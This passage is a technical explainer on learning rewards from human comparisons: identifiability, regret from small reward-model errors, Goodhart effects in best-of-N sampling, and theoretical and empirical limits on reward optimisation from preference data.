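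If the results of actions are certain, each policy leads to one known course of events, and the agent can find the best policy from an ordering of these. If results are random, each policy is a lottery over courses of events, as in the database example, and the agent may also need to know the size of the gaps in value between them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons between courses of events are not always enough to find an optimal policy, but comparisons between lotteries over them are.

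Comparing clips of different lengths can help. If a person compares a clip of two B events with a clip of one A event, their choice shows whether A is worth more than two Bs. How much such comparisons reveal depends on which clips are possible in the environment.

A reward function can also be good enough in one environment and useless in another. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two rooms give the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so we can't tell them apart from an agent's behaviour. In a new environment where the action leads only to the blue room, the action is worth 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second.

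### Small errors and large losses

Regret is the true reward an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one. A reward model can be accurate on average and still cause high regret, because optimisation favours options whose reward the model overestimates.

Suppose that the true rewards of replies to a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores almost all of them perfectly. But one reply in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worthless, and the model gives it a score of 10. The average error is about 0.01, and the model ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. Best-of-N sampling then gives these results:

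| Replies sampled | Chance of including a flawed reply | Average true reward of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Acting on this model eventually loses all the value, even though it misranks only 0.2% of pairs, because it puts the worst replies at the top. The wrong direction in the disc misranked 10% of pairs but lost almost no value, since it mostly confused options of similar value. Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't distinguish these cases.

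The rise and fall in the table is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a wide range of simulated environments. It proposes a rule for stopping optimisation early that provably avoids the decline, and a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain.

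### How much reward can comparisons support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a more encouraging result. Each possible reply has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons, and the trained model may diverge from the starting model by at most K. For best-of-N sampling, K is about log N − 1 when N is large. A fraction p of all replies is suitable for any given prompt. However the developer uses the comparisons, the average improvement in true reward is at most

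σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Optimisation far beyond K = log(pM) can't help, because the data don't support it. The limit on improvement rises slowly with more data. If every reply is suitable, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ.

They also show how to achieve an improvement of the same order when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model:

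1. Choose about √(2M) replies without using any information about their rewards.
2. Compare each pair of them once.
3. Score each reply by its share of wins.
4. For each prompt, pick the suitable reply with the highest score, or the highest in a random subset if K is small.

This is the Borda count, which gives the right ordering under the Bradley-Terry model. Each score averages over many opponents, so as the number of replies grows, the noise cancels out and the expected gap between the top-scoring reply's reward and the highest reward in the group shrinks to zero. Perfect selection would improve the reward by about 2.5σ with 100 replies (4,950 comparisons) and about 3.2σ with 1,000 replies (499,500 comparisons).

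The theorem is consistent with the example of the flawed replies because it uses a different kind of reward model. This model gives each reply the average true reward that the comparisons imply, so a reply that nobody has compared gets the overall average, not an extreme score. Optimising the model can't backfire on average, because the reward it predicts for a policy equals the policy's expected true reward. But to compute the model, the developer must know the distribution of rewards and how noise depends on the gaps between rewards. The theorem therefore assumes much of the information about scale that an ordering lacks.

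It also treats replies as unrelated, whereas real reward models generalise from one reply to another. Aouad and colleagues tested whether the square-root-of-log pattern still holds by training three sizes of reward model on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger one. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in the best improvement at each data size, compared with at most 57% for a straight line in M. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Adding Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed a third of the labels, didn't change the pattern much.

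The labels came from a model instead of people, so the true reward was known exactly. Aouad and colleagues could therefore find the amount of optimisation that gave the highest true reward for each reward model. A developer who has only human comparisons can't observe this amount directly.
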